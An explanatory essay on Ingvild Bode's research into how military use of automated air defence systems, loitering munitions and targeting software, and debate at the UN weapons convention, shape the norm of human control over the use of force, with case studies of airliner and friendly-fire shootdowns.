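# Ingvild Bode on how military practice and UN debate shape the norm of human control over the use of force

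## Two ways international norms form: military practice and public debate

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics, directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark. She studies international norms, which are shared understandings of appropriate behaviour, whether written into law or held as unwritten social expectations. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, she asked how states have come to think about human control over weapons that can pick out targets by themselves. She argues that militaries, through the way they design, train crews for and operate existing weapons with autonomous functions, have made a reduced human role in particular decisions to use force seem normal and appropriate. Participants in the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons, she adds,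 have ignored this development, distanced themselves from it or endorsed it, but have not scrutinised it. The article is part of AutoNorms, a project that Bode leads with about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. The project follows military practice in China, Japan, Russia and the United States, according to *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), a profile on the council's website.

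An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. States discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Bode and Huelss (2018) recount in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that the treaty's members held three informal expert meetings from 2014 and then, in December 2016, created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The group had a mandate only to discuss the issue, and it had not begun negotiating by early 2024, according to Bode and Huelss (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*. The members broadly agree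 that people should keep control, often described as "meaningful" control, over the use of force. Human control here means people's ability to understand, decide on and answer for a use of force. The members disagree about how much of that ability a weapon's crew must have.

### Norms as the outcome of argument

Most researchers look for the origins of international norms in diplomatic forums like the GGE. In an influential 1998 article, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described "norm entrepreneurs", people and organisations who try to persuade a critical mass of states to take up a new norm. Both were constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states do, alongside power and interest. Early constructivists treated a norm's entry into law as the goal and endpoint of its emergence, and then studied how states came to comply. Scholars of nuclear weapons likewise traced how a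 prohibition on their use developed after 1945, but paid much less attention to how their use had come to seem acceptable in the first place.

Antje Wiener and other critics complicated this account. Wiener argues that states constantly dispute what a norm means, and that these disputes create and change the norm, so it is never finished. Bode and her regular co-author Hendrik Huelss accept much of this, but they object that Wiener's followers, like the earlier generation, still look mainly at what people do and say in public.

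In 2018 Bode and Huelss also criticised the choice of which norms get studied. Wiener had ranked norms by generality, with fundamental norms such as human rights at the top and standardised procedures at the bottom. In her view, procedures put fundamental norms into effect and attract little ethical dispute. Bode and Huelss thought procedures could also shape fundamental norms, because a procedure that nobody disputes can determine, without drawing attention, what a fundamental norm means in practice. They called these standards of what is suitable within an organisation "procedural norms". Their military examples include efficiency, obedience to orders and the survival of one's own troops.

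### From usual to appropriate

Bode defines a practice as a patterned way of doing something in a social setting. Operational practices, such as designing a weapon, training its crew or operating it, usually take place out of public view. Normativity is the "ought" in a norm, the sense that some conduct is right or just. Normality is the sense that some conduct is usual or standard, and it grows out of repetition. In their 2024 essay, Bode and Huelss proposed that normality can come before normativity, whereas researchers have mostly assumed that states first agree on what is right and their conduct then settles into a new normal. Bode uses "practice-based normativity" for ideas of appropriate conduct that arise from operational practices, and "public-deliberative normativity" for those that arise from open discussion and negotiation.

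A target profile, the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force, illustrates the reversal. Sensors detect heat shapes, radar signatures, sounds or patterns in an image, and designers must decide which of these readings will count as a tank. Suppose a munition identifies armoured vehicles by their heat. If its designers require a close match, it will miss some real tanks (false negatives). If they loosen the match, it will miss fewer tanks but hit more buses (false positives). As long as tanks and buses can produce similar readings, no setting eliminates both errors, so someone has to choose an acceptable rate. Bode and Huelss point out that militaries want few false negatives. That favours broad profiles, which also include unintended targets. The number chosen for the specification therefore determines what the weapon treats as a target and how much danger bus passengers are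 in.

Instructors teach the number, or its consequences, as the way the system works. Crews operate the system for years, mostly without incident, and learn how far to trust it. Engineers take the old error rate as the starting point for the next model. Nobody argues at any stage that this degree of risk to bystanders is right. Yet eventually colleagues might see a crew member who insisted on checking every target personally as slow or badly trained, which is already a judgement about how a person ought to behave. The example is invented, but it follows the sequence Bode and Huelss describe, in which conduct that people repeat together can come to seem normal, then increasingly acceptable, and perhaps even desirable.

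Their 2018 article offers an explanation for the last step. Officers first adopt a technology because it is effective, for example because it reacts faster than a person or keeps their own soldiers out of danger. Over time, they can come to see using it as the proper way to act. The organisational theorists James March and Johan Olsen had distinguished a logic of consequences from a logic of appropriateness, and Bode and Huelss suggest that the first can spill over into the second. They also note that armed forces are organised around control, which creates pressure in the opposite direction. The US military has cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after heavy spending, partly because of what one analyst called a cultural disinclination to hand attack decisions to software. Practice could therefore entrench either a demanding standard of human control or a weak one.

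Bode and Huelss also use "normal" in a statistical sense. One of their cases is Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that searched mobile phone records for unusual patterns of movement that might point to terrorist activity. It singled out Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist in Pakistan whose reporting trips produced an unusual pattern, as a member of Al Qaeda. Skynet resembled what the military now calls a decision support system, software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to the people who decide. It did not automate any decision to kill. "Normal" here described patterns in phone records, whereas the argument about norms concerns routines that the people involved have come to accept. Skynet is relevant to that argument only if officials came to regard such output as a proper basis for choosing whom to attack. Michael Hayden, a former director of the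 agency, said "We kill people based on metadata", which suggests that some did.

### Practices and "state practice"

Customary international law arises where states behave consistently and believe that the law requires or allows them to do so. This belief is known as *opinio juris*, and the Statute of the International Court of Justice defines custom as "a general practice accepted as law". Bode uses "practices" in a much wider sense. In a second article of the same year, *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (2023), she explained why the practices she studies do not meet the legal test. They are neither widespread nor uniform, and the states involved do not consistently state a legal belief about them. A design team that picks an error rate makes no claim about what the law permits, and other governments cannot object to a choice they don't know about.

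Bode can account for the importance of such practices, even where a lawyer might see no legal importance in them, by distinguishing the international legal order from a broader international normative order. The legal order consists of treaties, resolutions and established custom, while the normative order also includes every accepted reading of the legal rules and expectations that have no tie to law. Rules on the use of force leave a lot of room for interpretation, and what militaries do within that room can have either of two effects. It may slowly change how states understand a provision of humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Or the provision may keep its meaning on paper while expectations in practice shift, so that it restrains militaries less than it used to. Someone looking only for new customary law would miss the second effect. Human control is especially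 vulnerable to that effect because, as Bode notes, no provision of humanitarian law requires that weapons stay under human control, and lawyers have to infer the requirement from rules that assume a human decision-maker.

### Landmines and targeted killing

The broad history of landmines fits Bode's account well. Armies used anti-personnel mines widely from the Second World War, but public discussion of them began only in the 1970s, in the talks that led to the CCW. The Ottawa Treaty banned them in 1997. Bode and Huelss find a similar lag for submarines, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. Mines even have a crude target profile, since enough weight on a plate sets them off.

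Armies used mines for decades before the public debate about them began, but this doesn't establish that a norm existed in the meantime. Armies may have laid mines because they were cheap, effective and not prohibited, which is as consistent with having no norm as with having a permissive one. Manuals, training courses or internal disputes in which officers treated mine-laying as the correct way to hold a position would help to decide between these readings, but Bode and Huelss base the example on its chronology. The example also counts against a fatalistic reading of the theory, because a public campaign made mines illegitimate for the states that joined the treaty despite half a century of routine use.

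Bode classes targeted killing, by contrast, as a largely deliberative case, in which states contested a norm by arguing openly. The term covers a state's deliberate, premeditated killing of selected individuals whom it does not hold in custody. Before September 2001 most governments, including that of the United States, publicly condemned the practice, and those that used it kept quiet. Afterwards the United States and Israel defended it in legal language as self-defence, stretching ideas such as imminence and necessity to fit. Armed drones promised precise strikes at no risk to a pilot, which made the killings look appropriate in a functional sense, as an efficient way to do the job. As evidence of public support, Bode and Huelss cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat.

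The political scientist James Igoe Walsh has argued that politics, not technology, drove the rise of both drones and targeted killing. Bode replies that the two are too entangled to analyse separately. She also grants that unmanned aircraft had been available for some time before the attacks of 11 September 2001 removed some of the social constraints on using them. This supports much of Walsh's argument, since the technology already existed and the practice spread when the politics changed.

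Bode is cautious about how far the norm has moved. Only a handful of states regularly carry out targeted killings, the United States and Israel far more than the rest. Many governments have said nothing, and international lawyers disagree about what that silence means. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, declared that justice had been done when American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, but there was an uproar when an American strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. Whatever acceptance exists covers terrorist suspects, not the officials of other states. Bode therefore calls the area contested and thinks the old norm against assassination is largely intact. Two decades of conspicuous repetition by the world's strongest military fell short of producing a settled norm, which is a reason for caution in assuming that repetition is enough elsewhere. Hidden practices may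 become accepted more easily, since nobody has to defend them in public, but this is a conjecture that cannot be tested with the targeted killing case.

### Does practice make norms?

Bode's argument starts from the observation that people design, crew and operate weapons in patterned ways, mostly out of sight. Secrecy makes this hard to check, and crews' habits leave far less of a record than public negotiations, which produce speeches and working papers. Bode's team has worked around this by interviewing experts, observing the CCW meetings from 2017 to 2021, and reading manufacturers' brochures and press releases. They also compare military systems with better-documented civilian ones that use much the same technology. Accidents are another source of information. Bode told Ruigrok that after air defence crews had shot at their own side, more people spoke up and more reports appeared. This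 evidence is skewed, however, because disaster inquiries record systems on some of their worst days, while a norm would form through ordinary use.

The practices must also carry values as well as technique, and the argument is strongest on this point. Choosing an error rate that trades missed tanks against buses destroyed by mistake is a moral choice, even though an engineer may regard the rate as a technical parameter. Bode and Huelss add a survey by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, in which values such as performance and efficiency ranked far above the needs of society or possible harms. Those papers are general research rather than weapons work, so they show only what habits of mind designers may bring with them.

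The difficult part is explaining how a "usual" practice becomes "appropriate", because doing something often does not make it right. Philosophers since David Hume have warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is". Some practice theorists deliberately avoid the question. Ralph and Gifkins (2017), in *The purpose of United Nations Security Council practice*, note that Vincent Pouliot, a leading figure in the field, does not intend his work as a contribution to normative theory. In a study of Russia and the West, he and Iver Neumann described their main concept as "devoid of any normative charge".

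Bode can answer Hume easily, because her claim is about what a group of people regard as right, and she does not say that practice makes anything right. She gave Ruigrok the example of slavery, which people once treated as normal and proper. In that sense it was a norm, although people now condemn it. But this answer changes what she has to prove. If a norm consists in what practitioners believe they should do, then even a long record of what they do is only indirect evidence for it. The idea of functional appropriateness closes part of the gap between action and belief, since soldiers clearly do hold beliefs about how one ought to act under fire, including beliefs about speed and obedience.

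But once efficiency counts as a kind of appropriateness, it becomes hard to say which habits are not norms. Bode and Huelss ask whether every norm involves normativity, but they set the question aside as a philosophical one beyond the scope of their essay and adopt a broad definition. Bode adds that not every practice produces a norm, and that a practice's influence depends on how many actors perform it and who they are. These limits help measure how influential a habit is, but they don't distinguish habits from norms. Her account could easily include a better test, which is how people react when somebody departs from the routine. If colleagues object, or the person feels obliged to explain, the routine involved a sense of what people ought to do, and if nobody minds, it was only a habit.

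Specialists in contestation have a different objection, that their work already covers all this. Wiener counts neglect and disregard of a norm as ways of disputing it, and Anette Stimmer and Lea Wisken wrote in 2019 about contestation by action alone. Bode and Huelss answer that the behaviour in such studies still takes place in some public setting, where other governments and researchers can observe it. The difference is real but narrower than they sometimes imply, and Bode herself has written that hidden operational practices can be a form of behavioural contestation. Their approach remains distinctive where no agreed norm exists yet to contest, as seemed to be the case with human control over weapons when militaries first automated parts of targeting.

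Bode and Huelss respond to the criticism that their categories blur by calling the split between normality and normativity an ideal type, a deliberate simplification for analysis; in real conduct the two are inseparable. Bode says the same of the split between deliberative and operational practices. This is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but it makes the causal claim harder to test, because researchers who can't separate the usual from the appropriate in an actual case can't observe one turning into the other. Bode and Huelss concede this. They call the relationship an unsolved challenge for research, ask for detailed studies of how the normal might become normative, and treat it as an empirical question whether norms shape practice in a given field or practice shapes norms. Such a study needs weapons with a long record of use, a human role that changed during that time, and enough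 public failures for outsiders to see how the crews worked. Air defence systems, in service with automated functions since the 1970s, come closest to meeting those conditions.

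## What existing weapons have made acceptable as human control

Most of Bode's evidence on human control comes from air defence systems, which find, track and shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 89 states operating them. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that decades of automation have left operators with little real say in particular decisions to fire, and that militaries have tacitly come to treat this as appropriate. Their evidence that operators have little say is much stronger than their evidence that militaries accept this.

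### Studying secret weapons from outside

Tom Watts, a specialist in American security policy, and Bode compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states. They drew on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry factsheets, think-tank reports, the trade press and existing databases. For each system, they recorded what it can do automatically and how upgrades have changed that. Where they could find figures, they also noted how quickly it can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once. They use these two figures as rough proxies for human control, because a crew facing many targets in a few seconds has little time to deliberate.

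Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite. Ministries and manufacturers rarely publicise failed tests, and they use the word "autonomous" in different ways. Companies also have reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to customers and play it down at the UN. The biggest gap is in how the weapons are used, because rules of engagement, the orders on when a crew may fire, change with the situation and outsiders seldom see them. The catalogue can therefore show that a ship's gun can fire automatically, but not how often its crew allows it to do so.

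Informal contacts fill some of the gap. Ruigrok reports that Bode's team talks to diplomats on the margins of UN meetings and attends closed expert sessions, where participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. These conversations help the researchers judge what is plausible, though readers cannot check them. Bode and Watts rely mainly on accident investigations to establish what crews did.

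### From gunner to supervisor

In the Second World War, anti-aircraft gunners followed enemy planes by eye. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the target's movement, but a sailor still kept the crosshairs on the aircraft. Supersonic aircraft and missiles then gave crews less time to react. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying anti-ship missiles, which made navies especially worried about reaction time. The French Crotale, the Soviet AK-630M and the American Phalanx all entered service between 1978 and 1980 and could track and target fully automatically.

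In such a system, radar detects an object and a computer calculates its speed and course. The software compares these with stored profiles and, on some systems, sends a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. If there are several threats, it ranks them. In manual mode, a person authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its preset conditions unless a person stops it, so an operator's hesitation doesn't prevent a launch as it would in manual mode.

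Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes operators as having changed from active controllers to passive supervisors. Supervisors lose situational awareness because they may have nothing useful to do for long periods and must then understand a crisis at once. The systems are also too complex for most operators to know when the output is unreliable. The American Patriot, for example, uses more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle. Operators often have only seconds to decide. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Much of the detailed evidence comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years. That experience makes him unusually well placed to judge, but he is one specialist writing mostly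 about one weapon.

Bode told Ruigrok that a supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds to approve a target. Suppose a symbol labelled "cruise missile" appears on an operator's screen. She spends two seconds reading it and three more checking the object's height and speed. The object hasn't answered the friend-or-foe query, but an airliner without a military transponder or a friendly jet with a broken one wouldn't either. To rule these out, she needs civil flight data or a call to headquarters, and she has five seconds left. The height and speed came from the same radar as the label, so they don't independently confirm it. If she refuses and the label is right, people near her may die. She will probably approve, and her approval will have added almost nothing to the software's classification. This is nominal human control, in which a person formally decides but lacks the time, information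 or mental capacity to do so properly.

The timings in this example are invented, and the published ones need careful interpretation. Bode and Watts list reported response times of about six seconds for several short-range systems and nine to ten for Russia's S-400. These figures describe how fast the equipment can work in automatic mode, not how long a crew has to think. In the accidents Bode and Watts studied, crews had from about ten seconds to four minutes to think.

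### Five aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending, and a senior officer who could have checked did not. The captain also did not realise that Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American plane landing on a carrier. He had about four minutes to decide. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and concluded that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

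The Vincennes case shows that a complex display can confuse a crew in its first battle. It is poor evidence of excessive trust in machines, because a crew that trusted the display more would have seen the airliner climbing. Bode and Watts blame the complexity of human-machine interaction. Other likely factors were the gunboat fight and the looser rules of engagement that the US Navy had adopted after an Iraqi attack killed 37 American sailors the year before.

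The destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, with 298 people on board, provides the least evidence about automation. A Russian-made Buk launcher fired the missile from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The launcher was apparently operating without its command vehicle and main radar, so its crew lacked the data to tell an airliner from a military transport. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the level of human control remains uncertain.

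Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is the best example of the ten-second problem. An Iranian crew shot it down with a Tor-M1 system near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, hours after Iran had attacked bases that housed American troops. According to Iranian commanders, the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. But if the crew did mistake the airliner for a cruise missile, the system was probably in manual mode, because the two fly so differently that the software would not have misidentified the airliner. The account also comes from officials who were blaming the crew.

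The best evidence comes from Iraq in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the system received no reply to its friend-or-foe query. The crew had about a minute to respond, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old fresh out of training. British investigators found that the Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Exercises had already exposed the weakness of the friend-or-foe equipment. Other factors contributed, including possible faults in the Tornado's own transponder, but in this case the software did misclassify the aircraft and people accepted the classification.

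### Weapons that wait for a target

A loitering munition is an expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examines 24 models that at least 16 states have acquired. Loitering munitions travel, whereas air defence systems protect a ship or base and mostly engage military objects. Of the 24 models, 14 can target people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated, urban areas.

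The anti-personnel and anti-armour models can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 kilometres. The longest range covers up to about 7,850 square kilometres, roughly three times the size of Luxembourg, though a crew can search a much smaller area. Still, people who launch such a weapon may not know what it will hit, and civilians may enter the area before it finds a match.

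Most manufacturers say that a person approves each strike. Bode and Watts think many of these weapons nevertheless have a latent ability to attack unaided, which an army under pressure might use. They infer this largely from promotional material and executives' remarks. In a 2023 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they quote the head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade munition, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". The remark is a sales claim about what is possible and is not evidence of how soldiers use the weapon.

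The dispute over the Turkish-made Kargu-2 shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish how a weapon was used. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it the previous year to attack militias without human supervision. STM, the manufacturer, replied that an operator fully controls every mission. But Bode recounts that before the panel's report, STM had advertised the weapon as having both autonomous and manual modes. Neither of STM's statements establishes how the weapon was used in Libya.

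The claim about a minimal standard also fits loitering munitions less well than it fits air defence. An operator with a video feed may see more, and have longer to look, than one watching symbols on a radar screen. Bode and Watts write that the principle of keeping a human "in the loop" is accepted for these weapons. If so, practice has so far upheld a norm that a person must approve the strike, though it is unclear how good that approval is and how long the norm will last. A Ukrainian officer, Yaroslav Honchar, said in October 2022 that his country was already conducting fully robotic operations, so the norm may be weakening.

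### Software that suggests targets

Decision support systems affect human control before anyone aims a weapon, although people still formally make the decisions. Bode reviewed these systems in 2024 with Anna Nadibaidze and Qiaochu Zhang, and drew on that review in her 2025 policy note. The best-reported examples are the US military's Project Maven and systems used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

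Software can shape a targeting decision at several points. For example, one analyst might accept a program's match between a phone and a suspect, a second might accept a program's ranking of suspects, and a commander might then approve a strike from the resulting list. All three have made decisions, but the second analyst and the commander may never have seen the evidence behind the match. Bode argues that such arrangements can turn staff into cogs. She adds that a higher tempo leaves less time for doubt, and that automation bias may combine with action bias, a preference for acting over waiting.

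Her evidence here comes largely from press investigations, such as *+972 Magazine*'s 2024 report on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. She treats the few well-reported cases as representative, which is a large assumption because most armies keep this practice secret. In April 2026 she told Ruigrok that militaries were using AI in war much more than when her project began in 2020, citing Ukraine and the more recent war involving Iran. Wider use makes the problem more urgent, but it isn't evidence of how carefully people check what the software suggests.

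### From weak control to accepted control

Weak human control can persist without a norm that makes it acceptable. A navy that expects supersonic missiles may see automatic fire as a regrettable necessity, and an army may put up with a badly designed control station because a new one costs too much. Neither has to think that operators should have a smaller role. Bode's policy note says the norm is unintentional, the result of small steps over decades. Such steps can produce a norm, but they can also produce a problem that nobody has fixed yet.

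Bode and Huelss (2022) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* that norms form around perceived operational advantages, and that once one military adopts a technology, others feel pressure to follow. This gives them a reply to the objection that militaries automated out of necessity, because a belief that only machines are fast enough would be part of how the norm develops. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, expressed that belief in 2019, saying that today's reaction times left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. But their broad definition of norms is a problem here too, because if every sincere belief in necessity counts as a norm, no evidence could show that militaries automated out of necessity alone.

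Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, so the Army had a reason to use the Patriot's automatic mode against them. Between the two Gulf wars, it also reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews because it was so confident in that mode. This second choice is more telling because necessity did not dictate it. It implied a view of how much an operator needed to contribute.

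American law also requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defence systems of this kind use lethal force. The phrase has never had an exact definition, and Hawley thinks that in practice little more than a "warm body" at the control station satisfies it. If he is right, the Army had a formal rule of human control and a shared understanding of how little would satisfy it, which is close to what Bode means by a norm set by practice.

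The aftermath of the 2003 shootdowns is partly evidence against this. The Army called the friendly-fire rate, two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, unacceptable, and new rules then required crews to get authorisation from Air Force controllers before firing. Bode and Watts mention this in a footnote and regard such measures as tactical changes that left the growth of automation unquestioned. But the commanders' reaction suggests that they did not think the existing control was appropriate. They made training only slightly longer, though, and a later attempt to reform it changed little. The Patriot record suggests that the Army tolerated weak control until it caused a scandal, then tightened the rules without giving operators a more active role.

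Bode has not published enough evidence to extend this from one American system to an international norm. Eighty-nine states own air defence systems, but we can't tell from ownership how each state trains its crews or when it permits automatic fire. Bode accepts that such practices are not uniform.

### The choice of cases and the place of control

Bode and Huelss's 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, uses the same five incidents. Reviewing it in Strategic Studies Quarterly, US Navy commander Jason Highley objected that all five involved human failure and that Bode and Huelss had ignored a much larger number of successes. Bode and Watts had argued that "human error" is too simple a label when designers have given operators a task they cannot perform well. They chose the incidents for the quality of the records and say similar dynamics appear in other shootdowns.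 One of their examples, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, does not support this claim, because a Soviet fighter pilot shot the plane down in 1983.

Highley's point about successes is a strong objection to any claim that automation makes air defence more dangerous, because an error rate can't be calculated from five failures alone. It is a weaker objection to the claim about norms, because a crew that approves a target in six seconds exercises no more judgement when the target is correct than when it is wrong. Years of success could also make the routine seem more acceptable, as the Army's confidence in the Patriot did.

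Control can only be called "diminished" by comparison with an earlier level. Bode and Watts start from wartime gunners who tracked planes themselves, but they have no measure of those gunners' judgement. Automation also began before the systems in their catalogue. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes SAGE, an American air defence network whose computers could eventually send updates to weapons without human intervention, and the US Navy began work on a smaller version in 1956. Some upgrades improve what operators can see. The Crotale, for example, gained an infrared camera that helps its crew tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Bode can show that machines took over more tasks, but not how much control remained at each stage.

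Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, argues that the final decision to use force comes at the end of a long process in which many people exercise control. Planners choose where to place a battery, commanders set its rules, and engineers define what counts as a missile. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* similarly argues that designers, developers and campaign planners contribute to human control. Highley adds that Aegis in automatic mode does only what people have prescribed, and that the crew can switch that mode off at any time.

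Bode and Watts agree that control involves many people, but they hold that the person at the point of use is decisive. The Patriot case supports them, because planners and engineers had set the system's limits in advance and those limits failed when a friendly jet matched the wrong profile. It also supports Ekelhof, because the engineers were exercising human control, though badly, when they set such broad criteria. Bode has since moved some way towards Ekelhof's view. In 2025 she called for assigning roles to particular people across a system's whole life, and in 2026 she told Ruigrok that designers often make the choices that determine control. Her evidence that operators have weak control shows that they are not a reliable safeguard against mistakes others made earlier, but it does not prove that human control as a whole is weak.

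Automation may also improve accuracy, and on the Vincennes the crew made an error that the computer did not. Bode and Watts respond that manufacturers have a commercial interest in claiming precision, and that a weapon can strike exactly where its software directs it and still hit the wrong thing. They don't compare error rates between more and less automated systems, so they cannot rule out that automation saves lives overall. Bode and Huelss also argue that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity, an objection that would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes. That is a reason to want a stricter norm, but it isn't evidence about which norm militaries already follow.

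## How states at the UN have responded to existing practice

Air defence crews had been using automatic modes for more than thirty years when the CCW's members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. Bode finds that diplomats did not ask how this use had affected human control, or whether they were content with the result. In some of her writing, she adds that their failure to ask amounted to approval of a weak standard.

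### Four ways debate can meet practice

In her 2023 article, Bode distinguished four ways a public debate can interact with norms that practice has already formed. She drew them from the history of arms control, and she and Huelss set them out again in their 2024 essay.

Negative acknowledgement means that people in the debate draw attention to the harm a practice does, as in the campaign against landmines. Bode and Huelss expect this to change practice more than any other response, because practitioners may rethink their conduct under scrutiny or have to obey new rules. How much practice changes depends mainly on whether the rules are legally binding and how states verify and implement them.

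Positive acknowledgement means that people in the debate confirm that a practice is appropriate. Bode and Huelss expect practitioners who receive this public approval to commit more strongly to the practice. Ban Ki-moon positively acknowledged targeted killing in at least one case, when he welcomed the death of Osama bin Laden.

In a collision, some states criticise a practice and create a new framework against it while others carry on as before, so two incompatible ideas of what is normal exist side by side. Bode and Huelss give the example of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members to pursue disarmament but leaves five recognised nuclear powers with their arsenals in the meantime. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its members from possessing, using or threatening to use them. Many states belong to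 both treaties, but the five nuclear powers have joined only the first.

Scholars disagree about whether the newer treaty affects anyone outside it. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, cite a critic who doubts that it can put pressure on governments convinced that nuclear weapons are useful. They lean towards the treaty's supporters, who think it stigmatises the weapons and makes them politically harder to keep. The example is an odd one for Bode's theory because it involves no hidden routine. Governments announce nuclear deterrence as policy and defend it in public, so both sides argue their positions openly.

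The fourth possibility is ignorance, in which nobody in the debate raises the practice. Participants may not know about it or may prefer not to discuss it, which is why Bode and Huelss write of "(wilful) ignorance". In this case, they expect debate and practice not to influence each other directly, and practice to continue much as before. An example would be diplomats who draft principles for future weapons without mentioning the Patriot. The four types can occur together, and one can give way to another, as ignorance of landmines gave way to criticism after the 1970s.

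### Ignoring existing weapons

Bode reports three responses to existing systems at the GGE. One of them, silence, is the hardest to document because it leaves no statement to quote. The closest thing to a record of it is the set of eleven guiding principles that the group agreed in 2019, which name no weapon then in service. Bode and colleagues describe the principles as the group's only tangible outcome by early 2023. The principles call for human-machine interaction that keeps the use of weapons lawful, but Bode notes that they leave the required quality of control unclear.

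The diplomats had good reasons for this. Their mandate covered "emerging technologies", and the CCW decides by consensus, so a text that cast doubt on weapons as common as air defence systems would have had little chance of being adopted. Another explanation, from Bode and Watts, is that participants assumed these systems already worked under strict limits and so saw no problem to discuss.

### Keeping existing weapons out of the debate

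Other governments argued that existing systems fell outside the discussion, some on the grounds that autonomous weapons did not exist yet. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a working paper for the group's April session, Russian officials complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" about weapons that nobody operated. British officials likewise held that no existing weapon met their definition of autonomous, according to *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, an article in the Indian journal Seminar. A second argument was that existing systems were a separate matter because they have human operators, as Bode's team records in CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a progress report on the AutoNorms project.

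China reached a similar result through its definition of LAWS. A 2018 Chinese position paper listed five essential features. The weapon must be lethal, must operate without human control throughout its task, must be impossible to stop once started, must kill regardless of circumstances or target, and must learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A Patriot battery fails to meet at least two of these criteria, since its crew can switch it off and it searches for particular kinds of target.

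The best argument for distancing is that a treaty needs a boundary, and states more readily give up weapons they don't yet own. China pointed to the 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. Governments that wanted much stricter rules reasoned similarly. In *Norm-making and the Global South*, Bode (2019) found that a growing number of states from the Global South were calling for a "preventive" ban on fully autonomous systems. So a government that treats the problem as a future one doesn't necessarily want to protect the weapons it has.

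China's proposed ban is much narrower than this reasoning requires, however. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so banning such weapons would restrict armies very little. Bode told Ruigrok that China's proposed prohibitions left out much of existing practice. Russia said with unusual frankness that it objected to defining LAWS by their ability to identify a target and order a strike because that definition would include automated systems already in service.

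The Russian paper also shows that delegations disagreed about this more than Bode's summaries suggest. In it, Russia complains that some states counted automated and semi-autonomous systems as LAWS and believed they were already in wide use. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors UN disarmament meetings, reported the same month that only a small group of states thought autonomous weapons did not exist. Still, a delegation can say that such weapons exist without examining how well their crews control them, and Bode criticises the lack of such an examination.

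### Praising existing weapons

The United States praised existing practice most clearly, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the August session. It named the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as cases in which "less human involvement might be more appropriate", because a machine can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner. It expected such cases to become more common as the technology improved.

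Bode describes this kind of response as treating existing systems as a gold standard of meaningful human control, which isn't quite what the Americans wrote. They objected to the term "human control" and to any fixed level of human involvement, and asked instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment". They pointed out that an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex may control the weapon fully while exercising almost no judgement, which is close to Bode's own complaint about nominal control. They added that automation can improve judgement by freeing an operator from basic tasks, and that taking control away from people sometimes serves their intentions better. Their example was a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed.

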